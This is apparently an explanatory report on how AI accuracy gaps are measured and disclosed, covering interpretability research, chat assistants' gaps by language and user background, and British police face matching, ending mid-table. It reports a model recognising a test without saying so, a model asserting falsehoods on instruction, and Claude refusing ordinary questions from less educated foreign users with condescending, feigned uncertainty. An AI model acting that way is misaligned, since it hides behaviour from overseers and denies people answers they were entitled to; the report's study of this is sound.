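Explanations are more useful to developers looking for the cause of a fault. For example, LIME showed that a model was identifying wolves by the snow in the background. A developer who knows this can test the model on wolves without snow and measure how often it fails. The same approach could work for the chest X-ray models that rely on a drainage tube instead of signs of the disease. If an explanation highlighted the tube, developers would have reason to test the model on X-rays of patients without one.

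Explanations of a model's outputs are best at revealing its weaknesses when developers already know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained models with faults. For one model, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to judge age by the tag. Explanations could confirm that a model relied on a visible tag if the researchers ran them on images containing it. The explanations were less effective when the fault was a blurred background, and they sometimes pointed to a fault that a model didn't have.

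Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model for use. None of the three types of explanation helped people detect a fault that nobody had told them about. Even with a warning about possible faults, only one type helped, and only when the fault was visible. That method tests whether a model relies on a concept that the user has to specify, such as stripes. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown faults.

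Explanations may also help users who know about a model's bias. They did in the lending experiment by Goyal and colleagues, though the benefit mostly undid harm that the explanations had caused. The best style of explanation may depend on the problem. In an experiment with more than 160 people, reported in *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) found that some styles were better at exposing unfairness across a whole model, and others at exposing unfair treatment in a particular case.

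Another option is to explain the bias itself. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to decide whether to grant prisoners parole. Participants decided alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a chart showing how biased the AI was and which inputs contributed to the bias. Their accuracy differed between Black and white prisoners by an average of 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with only the advice, and 11 with the advice and the chart.

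Chance could explain all of this apparent improvement. Each person made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. The researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap, so random differences did not cancel out, and these are larger with fewer decisions. By a rough calculation, someone who is right 60% of the time about both groups would have an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The unequal numbers therefore seem to matter, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that they would not. The charts were also randomly generated, so they could not have helped anyone correct a real bias.

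### Understanding the whole model

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. This could avoid some of the problems with post-hoc explanations, which often only approximate a model's behavior without examining its internal parts. But researchers are still far from completely understanding the largest models, and some leading teams have turned to more immediate goals.

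The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to focus on explaining networks fully. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that the company needs to investigate why its models misbehave. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

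*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One copy of the model describes the activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that the description is true. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so.

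The descriptions can also reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender from the conversation. A developer who sees this knows that the model could treat men and women differently, but still has to compare its answers to each group to find out whether it is less accurate for one of them.

Some researchers think fully understanding a model is more achievable than it seemed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one language model have a single main job and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate counts each neuron's positive and negative signals separately, and Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviour in a model, but usually detect harmful text less well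 than software trained to do so.

Even if Cammarata is right, a hospital that understood every neuron in its sepsis model would still need to know which patients developed sepsis before it could calculate how often the model is wrong about patients over 80.

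## Chat assistants: telling users about gaps across languages and groups

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude uses one large language model to answer questions on almost any subject from anyone. Its accuracy gaps are harder to measure than those of a hospital's sepsis model, which makes one kind of prediction that can later be checked against the patient's diagnosis. Nobody checks most of an assistant's answers. It might be right about 95% of school science questions but only 60% of questions about tenancy law, so an overall accuracy figure would depend mainly on which questions the tester chose.

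The assistant also seldom has information about who is asking. Hospital software can read a patient's age from the record, but a language model works from the text it receives. If two people type the same question and the model receives nothing else about them, the answers they get will be equally accurate apart from chance. A gap can arise when people write in different languages or dialects, when they ask about different things, or when the conversation includes details about them, such as their education.

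Someone who asks an assistant about their own chest pain is both the user and the person at risk from a wrong answer, so a warning can reach them directly. But they usually can't check the answer as a doctor could.

### When the model knows something about the user

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested how a description of the user affects a model's answers. They put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, which newer models have since replaced.

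On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English than when there was no biography. On the science questions, Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drops were not significant. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, country made almost no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Claude was less accurate for users from Iran.

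Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models showed no such increase. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. Claude refused to answer some questions about nuclear power or women's health from less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it discussed these topics with other users.

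Because the questions were identical, the biographies must have caused the differences. But a language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that they may be caricatures. Few people introduce themselves to an assistant this way, so the experiment can't show how much less accurate an assistant's answers are for real users with little education.

Such details matter more now that assistants can store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding an irrelevant user profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. This drop comes from having any profile and is not a gap between groups. *StabilityBench* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that are relevant to such gaps. One found that cues about the user's identity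 affected the accuracy of answers, and the other found that some minority groups got less accessible medical advice.

The affected person may also be someone the user describes, such as a doctor's patient. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and reported that 22 had found bias. That figure is probably too high. Their own summaries describe four of the studies as finding minimal bias or no significant bias, and they warn that researchers publish negative results less often. Many of the studies measured stereotypes in generated text instead of accuracy. One that measured accuracy found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnoses across racial groups.

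### Languages and dialects

Some recent models are about as accurate in a second language as in English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models from 2025 the same 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 percentage points higher in Persian. Grok 4 had the largest advantage for English, at 2.5 points, but its 90% interval reached 6.0 points, so the gap could be moderate. Engineering questions rely on equations that look the same in both languages, so the result may not apply to medical or legal advice.

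Accuracy can also vary between dialects of English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and rewrote them in other dialects. The three models correctly answered about 84% to 92% of the general knowledge questions in African American English and about 89% to 95% in Chicano English.

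This method exaggerates the gap because it counts the answers a model loses in a dialect but not those it gains. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in standard English and 80 in a dialect, but only 75 of them are the same questions. The model is equally accurate in both, but a tester who looks only at the 80 it got right in standard English will find that it got 75 of those, or 94%, right in the dialect, and report a six-point gap. Chance is less likely to explain differences between dialects, such as one model's loss of 14 points in African American English but only 6 in Chicano English on a set of yes-or-no questions.

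People who write English less fluently also get worse answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 downloadable models about 191,000 variants of real requests for help with writing. The quality of the answers differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests. The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did imitate the vocabulary and style of the request. This finding is about writing quality rather than accuracy, but it matters to people who use an assistant because they find it hard to write a formal letter in English.

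### What developers publish

Developers describe a new model in a *system card*, which is similar to a model card but longer and covers safety tests as well as abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that "Output quality varies by language." It gives an average accuracy of 94.0% on a general knowledge test in 42 languages. A model that scored 94.5% in 41 languages and 73.5% in the remaining one would have the same average.

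Anthropic publishes more detail in its documentation for programmers, where *Multilingual support* lists results on the same test for four newer models in 15 languages. The table shows four of those languages.

| Model | French | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
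| Haiku 5.5 | 97.7% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Each of these figures is a percentage of the same model's score in English, not an accuracy rate, and Anthropic does not state the English score on the page. If Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, its accuracy in Yoruba would be 87% of that, or 78.3%. It would get about 22 of 100 questions wrong in Yoruba and 10 in English, so a figure of 87% can mean that the error rate more than doubles.

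The scores also leave out questions that the model did not answer or that Anthropic's safety software blocked, up to 1.7% of the total for each score. These omissions hardly affect Haiku's 13-point gap in Yoruba, but they could change Fable 5.2's gap, which is only 1.5 points. Counting the missing questions as wrong would roughly double that gap if they were all in Yoruba, or eliminate it if they were all in English.

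Anthropic ran the models at their highest effort setting, which lets them reason for longer than many users will allow. The test is multiple-choice, so the results don't show how well a model explains, for example, a medicine's side effects in Yoruba. The table also omits Igbo and Chichewa, although the full test covers both and the system card lists them among the languages with little training data.

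The gaps were once much larger. In an older version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Yoruba scores ranged from 46.1% to 78.9% of the English ones. That version used a different translation of the test, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the current ones, but the translation is unlikely to explain such a large change.

OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* (2026) links to a list of the languages that ChatGPT supports, but the list does not show how accurate the answers are in each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than the previous model. However, the test relies on user reports. If people who write in Yoruba notice or report fewer mistakes, it will include fewer of the errors that affect them.

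Developers' reports on bias are also hard to compare. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, note that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 includes results from a standard test of stereotypes, Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro emphasises safety and review processes, and the report on DeepSeek 3 contains little or nothing about bias. Similarly, Dhar and colleagues found that Google's documentation of an earlier Gemini model lacked results by language.

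### Why the result depends on the test

Vladimirova and colleagues argue that results on the fairness of generated text are rarely comparable, because they depend on choices that testers don't report. To show this, they asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, using four kinds of request, and counted how many texts contained stereotyped words. The table shows the highest rate among the four groups.

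| Request | Texts with stereotyped words, worst group |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| List the facts of a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor who allows rates up to 5% would fail the model on stories but pass it on memos. Each rate comes from 200 texts, with Wilson intervals of about 18% to 29% for stories and 2% to 8% for memos. Chance therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the true rate for memos could still be above 5%.

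Models also generate text partly at random, a process called *sampling*, so the same request can produce different text each time. When Vladimirova and colleagues repeated the test with the same requests and five different random starting points, the worst group's rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. An auditor with a limit of 10% could pass or fail the same model depending on the run.

This experiment shows that the amount of stereotyping depends on the request, but it does not show that the gap between groups does. In stories, stereotyping was above 5% for all four groups. With the four kinds of request combined, the groups differed by at most about six percentage points on any measure. The experiment also looked at the people described in the texts, not the users who requested the texts.

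Refusals affect accuracy gaps more directly. Suppose a model refuses 36 of 1,000 questions from one group and 110 of 1,000 from another, close to Claude's rates in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, and answers 90% of the rest correctly for each group. If testers exclude refusals, accuracy is 90% for both groups. If they count refusals as failures, accuracy is 86.8% for the first group and 80.1% for the second. Users who wanted an answer and didn't get one would probably prefer the second method.

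Vladimirova and colleagues therefore propose a *Fairness Card* with eight required fields: the version tested, its intended use, the harms considered, the groups, the test procedure, the measures, any attempts to reduce bias, and plans for monitoring. The description of the test procedure must include the wording of the requests, the sampling settings and how refusals were handled. Developers would report refusal rates separately for each group.

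The card has to describe the product people use as well as the underlying model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains why this is difficult. A score measured without Anthropic's safety software describes a version the public can't use, and a score measured with it can become outdated whenever Anthropic changes the software. An assistant can therefore develop a new gap while its model stays the same, for instance if a stricter filter blocks more harmless questions in one language than another.

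One objection is that developers would fill in a Fairness Card to look responsible and change nothing. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises what developers disclose, not what counts as fair, so others can see and dispute their choices. They accept that a developer could pick test requests that make its system look good. Stating the exact wording of the requests makes this easier to catch, but only if someone else repeats the test with different ones. The card is also written for auditors and researchers, and few people will read one before asking an assistant a question.

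### Whether an assistant can report its own weak areas

An assistant could give the warning itself, but it would need an estimate of either its average accuracy in an area or the chance that a particular answer is wrong.

A chat assistant can't learn its average accuracy from training, because developers measure it after training ends. Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, for example, and Anthropic published its language scores in September. If someone asks how accurate it is in Yoruba, it can at best extrapolate from reports about older models, whose gaps were much larger. The deployer can fix this by putting the test results in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The assistant can then report measured figures instead of extrapolating.

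A model that recognises when it doesn't know a particular answer can decline to give one, which protects users even if nobody has measured its accuracy for their group. Newer models are not always better at this. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither had access to outside sources, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. An overall result doesn't show whether the model recognises its mistakes equally well in every language. If it declines when unsure in English but guesses in Yoruba, Yoruba speakers get more wrong answers and fewer warnings.

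A chat assistant's willingness to admit its limits seems to vary by language. *One Model, Many Personalities*, by a product manager who writes as hilaryan, describes Anthropic research that found Claude most candid about its limitations in Dutch, and most deferential and brief in Arabic. The researchers suggested uneven training data could be the cause. If so, how often users see a warning depends partly on the style of the training data in their language, not only on how often the answers are wrong.

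A model may also express doubt because of who is asking. In one refusal that Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote, Claude declined to give a "confident answer" because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village." They found that Claude answered such questions correctly for other users. A reader would take the refusal as a sign of real uncertainty, but it was a response to the user's biography.

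Developers ask their models to be honest about such things. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has included "honesty and transparency" among its five main values since October 2026. These documents set aims for training and don't guarantee the result. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert something false if it judges the harm to be low. A company that told its assistant to describe itself as equally accurate in every language might therefore get it to do so. Also, even a completely honest model can't report a gap it has no information about.

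### Deciding whom to warn

A deployer with good test results still has to decide who should see them. It could show everyone a notice that the assistant makes mistakes and is less accurate for some people. This requires no information about the user, but users can't tell from the notice whether it applies to them or which answers to check. General warnings had inconsistent effects in Vicente and Matute's experiments, which give little reason to rely on such a notice.

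A warning for a particular group is more useful, but the assistant would often have to guess who belongs to the group. Models can detect some clues to membership, such as dialect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, 2026) tested how well three versions of language models identified features of the dialect in 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning enabled, scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 means finding every feature without false alarms.

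Recognising features of a dialect is easier than identifying a person's group, since people borrow expressions and many members of a group write standard English. When the group is small, even an assistant that guesses well would often warn the wrong people. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users belong to a group, and the assistant recognises 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will warn 450 members of the group and 475 other people, so more than half the warnings will go to the wrong users.

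A wrong guess can offend people, and a correct one can reveal that the assistant has inferred something they chose not to mention. If a developer stores "probably not a native speaker" in a user's profile to show a warning, the model may also start giving that user worse answers, as the models did in the experiment with biographies. A separate program could choose the warning without passing the guess to the model, but the warning could still offend users or reveal what was inferred about them.

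The assistant can avoid much of this by using what the user has already provided.

| Cue | What the assistant has to guess | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | Nothing about the person | Misses people who write in English but find it difficult |
| A fact the user has stated, such as their age | Nothing, if the warning is about that fact | The fact may also change the answer |
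| Dialect or fluency | Whether the wording will affect the answer | Easily seems like a judgement of the person |
| Name or past conversations | Ethnicity, education or origin | Wrong guesses, stereotypes and loss of privacy |

The language of the question is the best of these cues. The assistant has to recognise it anyway in order to reply, and developers already measure accuracy by language. The warning also concerns the assistant's ability in Yoruba, not the user's background, so it applies equally to a native speaker and a student practising the language. If Haiku 5.5 were right about 90% of the test questions in English, a warning could read:

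> This assistant makes more mistakes in Yoruba than in English. In a test of general knowledge, it got about 22 of 100 questions wrong in Yoruba and 10 in English. Important facts are worth checking with another source. If you read English well, you can also ask again in English.

The assistant would have to show this in Yoruba, probably only once per conversation so that people don't tire of it.

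For dialect and fluency, the assistant can respond to the wording without labelling the writer. If a question is ambiguous, the assistant can say how it understood the question and let the user correct any mistake. This would catch misunderstandings, but not answers that are worse for other reasons, such as the plainer letters that less fluent requests produced in Zhou and colleagues' study.

A company that runs an assistant can also choose which model answers a question based on the question's language. Assuming both models answer about 90% of the questions correctly in English, sending Yoruba questions to Fable 5.2 instead of Haiku 5.5 would cut mistakes from about 22 in 100 to 11. Each answer would cost the company more, but it would not have to change either model or rely on users to act on a warning.

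## British police face matching: a known gap in a system kept in use

British police could also reduce a known accuracy gap without changing the model or relying on users to act on a warning. In 2024, police chiefs did this by raising the match threshold of the software that forces use to identify suspects from photographs, but they lowered it the following month because forces complained of getting too few leads. Since then, police have relied on staff to catch the software's extra mistakes about women and people from ethnic minorities. This is one of the few cases where outsiders can trace a gap measured in the laboratory to the officers who make arrests.

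### How a search works

Police forces across the UK share an intelligence system called the Police National Database. It holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police search them about 25,000 times a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) that the Home Office, the British interior ministry, published with the test results.

An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. Software made by the German company Cognitec scores how closely custody photographs resemble the picture. It ranks the closest matches and leaves out any that score below the threshold. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes a likely match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to look again and find other evidence before acting.

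A false match harms someone in the database who may have been nowhere near the crime, but does no direct harm to the person in the picture. Some people are in the database only because police once arrested them and then released them without charge.

### What the test found

The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British centre for measurement science, which reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally among six groups: Asian, Black and white men and women. For some searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer. When it did not, anyone the software returned was a false positive.

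With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But it also returns someone when the right person isn't in the database. The table shows the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
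| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The best-known figures are for the 0.80 setting, where a search for a Black person who was not in the database returned someone else 5.5% of the time. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The rate for white people was so low that its standard error was as large as the rate itself, so claims that the software is 100 times worse for Asian faces are imprecise, though chance can't plausibly explain the gap. At 0.70, the rate for Black people was only about four times the rate for white people, but the difference between the two rates was larger, at 39 percentage points.

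How often a list of matches is wrong also depends on how many of the people police search for are in the database. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women at a threshold of 0.80, and 100 of them are in the database. At the rates measured in the test, the software would find about 99 of those 100 and return strangers for about 89 of the other 900. Nearly half of the searches that returned matches would list only the wrong people. For white women, the share would be about 1%.

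NPL also estimated who would appear in the false matches if police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be about 7% of the people searched for but 27% of the top-ranked false matches. For Black women the figures would be 1% and 9%, and for white men 69% and 29%. These shares changed a great deal with the mix of people searched for, and NPL concluded that this mix can matter more than the bias in the software.

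The error rates in real searches are unknown. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database and has a different mix of people. Pictures from security cameras are also usually lower in quality than the volunteers' photographs.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) used internal documents to report that police chiefs learned of the gap in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become much less useful, and the NPCC reversed the change.

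In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have lost about seven correct matches in 100, but the police lost three-quarters of their results. Poor pictures may explain part of the difference, because they can score low even when the match is right. Some of the lost results must have been false matches, which the change was meant to remove. The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many of each kind disappeared, so it is weak evidence of how many suspects the police would have missed.

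A high threshold also produces a gap between groups in how often the software finds people who are in the database. At 0.90, it found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. Police therefore fail to identify people from some groups more often, which is a different harm from putting innocent people under suspicion.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office has said that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the threshold the police use. In NPL's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If the police use 0.75, the relevant false positive rate for Black women is 38.5%, not 9.9%.

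In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister explains that one chief constable sets the threshold for every force on behalf of the NPCC (Jones, 2026). The Home Office issues no guidance on it. The chief constable has to balance fairness against the need to find true matches, and the police have to consider both under the *public sector equality duty*, which demands "due regard" to equality but sets no maximum gap between groups. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's police force, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that the argument was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

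### Who learned of the gap, and when

| Who | When they learned of the results |
|---|---|
| Home Office officials | March 2024 (draft) |
| Police chiefs | September 2024 |
| Home Office ministers | October 2024 |
| Data protection regulator | Late November 2025 |
| The public | December 4, 2025 |

The results took six months to get from the Home Office to the police chiefs, who had the power to change the threshold and at first did so. The Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men.

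The information then stayed inside government and the police for more than a year. In an earlier written answer, Jones told Parliament that NPL delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication that October. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told it sooner. The office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police throughout.

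Other oversight was weak in the same period. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the post of biometrics commissioner, the specialist watchdog, was vacant for almost a year until November 2025. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in spring 2025, with the results still unpublished, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing an investigation.

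The operators got a reminder. By December 2025, the police had reissued their existing training and guidance, which tell trained users to check every match by eye and treat it with caution. The Home Office's account of this reminder mentions the checks but no error rates. An operator who reads only that every match needs checking has no reason to take more care over a Black woman than over a white man. A more specific warning was possible:

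> In tests, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match about 1 time in 10, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for white women. Ask a second operator, who has not seen your decision, to compare the faces.

Nobody has tested whether this would help, and the police would first need to correct the figures for the threshold they use.

### The case for relying on human checks

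The Home Office argues that the software's accuracy gap need not lead to unequal policing, because a match is intelligence rather than evidence and the software makes no decisions. The operator and the investigator must each compare the faces, and the investigator must then find something else that links the person to the crime. According to NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

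If the checks work, most false matches take up a few minutes of an operator's time and the innocent person never hears of them. The searches also help police identify suspects and missing or dead people. After a software update in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches as before.

The weakness in this argument is that NPL tested only the software, not the human checks, so its results can't show whether operators remove the bias, leave it unchanged or add to it. The operators' task is also harder than ordinary face comparison, because the software picks out the most similar faces from millions of photographs, and a false match will therefore tend to be a lookalike. And people often follow a system's wrong answers even after a warning that it makes mistakes, as the experiments with medical images showed.

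The absence of reported wrongful arrests was little reassurance, since a case would be known only if a force recognised and reported it. The elected commissioners who oversee the police said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

### An arrest a month after publication

On January 8, 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton. They suspected him of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that a facial recognition search had matched him with a man on security camera footage. Choudhury said the man looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary,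 but police held him for almost ten hours. His photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". In public, the force denied that the arrest was unlawful and said it was based on the investigating officers' own visual assessment. Both statements can be true, since the software may have been more likely to suggest the wrong man because he was Asian, and the officers may then have agreed with it. A single case can't show that the accuracy gap caused the mistake, since false matches happen to white people too. It does show that the checks can fail, because the officers had the footage and his photograph and arrested him anyway. According to Choudhury, the officers who came to interview him said they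 knew from comparing the footage with his photograph that he was not the suspect.

An officer told Choudhury that his case didn't need to be raised for wider learning within the organisation because senior bodies were already reviewing face recognition. Choudhury is suing the force, partly for breach of the Equality Act, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

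In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Office how it tracked arrests that followed a mistaken match, and how many there had been. The committee's letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), mentions several men from ethnic minorities who allege they were wrongfully arrested.

### What inspectors found in November 2026

When the Home Office published the test results, it asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported their findings on November 11, 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage, quotes the main ones.

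Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR is retrospective facial recognition) or that they had to make further enquiries before taking action against someone. Others did not always make enough enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the result so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

The Home Office's defence of the system depends on investigators knowing this. An investigator who treats a match as proof is also unlikely to consider that false matches are more common for some groups. The reminder may have gone to the wrong people. The Home Office says it was aimed at trained users of the database, but the inspectors' most serious findings concern the investigators who receive the matches. Words such as "some" and "a small number" don't show how common the problem was, only that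 the message had not reached everyone almost a year after the police reissued their guidance.

Some operators also submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. The inspectors confirmed that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes more people to false matches.

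*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face matching software, adds that police did not always record their searches. Without a record, nobody can check later why someone became a suspect, or count wrongful arrests by group. The article also gives the inspectors' count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 31, 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The share under the raised threshold was 14%, so forces were almost certainly using a much lower threshold, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches.

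The data protection regulator had reached similar conclusions in an audit that summer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, police complied with data protection rules less well in these searches than when scanning crowds with live cameras. The regulator asked for better training, clearer records and checks for bias.

### The replacement is not yet in general use

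The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia and committed £26 million to a new national service. In December 2025 it planned to test the service with police early in 2026, but in March 2026 Jones still said the test would happen in "the coming months". On November 4, the Home Office announced that forces will be able to introduce the new algorithm "from next year" (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). In December 2026, police are therefore still searching with the Cognitec software, apart from any trials. Biometric Update's *UK rights committee questions police use of FRT on children bias report* points out that they are also using an old version, despite several updates.

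The November announcement calls the new algorithm "without bias", which claims more than the test showed. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test states only that the algorithm has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. For the old software, NPL also found no significant differences in false positives between groups at a setting of 0.85, and no false positives at 0.90. The police had tried a stricter setting but abandoned it.

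The benefit of the new algorithm therefore depends partly on the threshold. If the algorithm finds enough suspects at a fair threshold, forces will have less reason to ask for a lower one. But the Home Office treats later changes to the settings as a matter for the police, so they could choose a lower threshold again. In March, the parliamentary committee asked whether police would have to stay within the fair settings.

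### Planned laws

The inspectors found that no comprehensive law governs face recognition, which makes it harder for forces to know what they may do and what safeguards the public needs. The government plans to change this through a Police Reform Bill. Under the November proposals, law enforcement technologies would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards, and the government would write a binding code of practice for police. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology.

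With these powers, a watchdog that knew the test results could have questioned the NPCC's decision to lower the threshold when it was made in 2024, instead of learning about it from journalists more than a year later. But the watchdog can do this only if someone gives it the results. After the gap became public, the biometrics commissioner, William Webster, called for timely publication of such research and asked the Home Office to consider how it would keep regulators informed. The November announcement includes a promise of independent tests but no deadline for publishing the results or sending them to the watchdog.

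## Is it enough to disclose a gap and leave the model as it is?

British officials knew for more than a year, without telling the public, that the police's face matching software was less accurate for some groups. Few people would defend that silence, but it is less clear whether publishing the gap promptly would have justified keeping the software in use.

A simpler case is a system that helps everyone but helps some people less. Suppose family doctors use software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In a year they see 3,000 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned patients with melanoma. Without the software, doctors recognise 70% of the melanomas in light-skinned patients and 60% in dark-skinned patients. With it, they recognise 90% and 75%, and raise no more false alarms. Both groups benefit, but the gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 15.

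### Four positions

The health service that runs the software could respond in four ways.

| Position | Melanomas found, light-skinned (of 3,000) | Melanomas found, dark-skinned (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the gap and deploy to everyone | 2,700 | 75 |
| Deploy only where the software works well | 2,700 | 60 |
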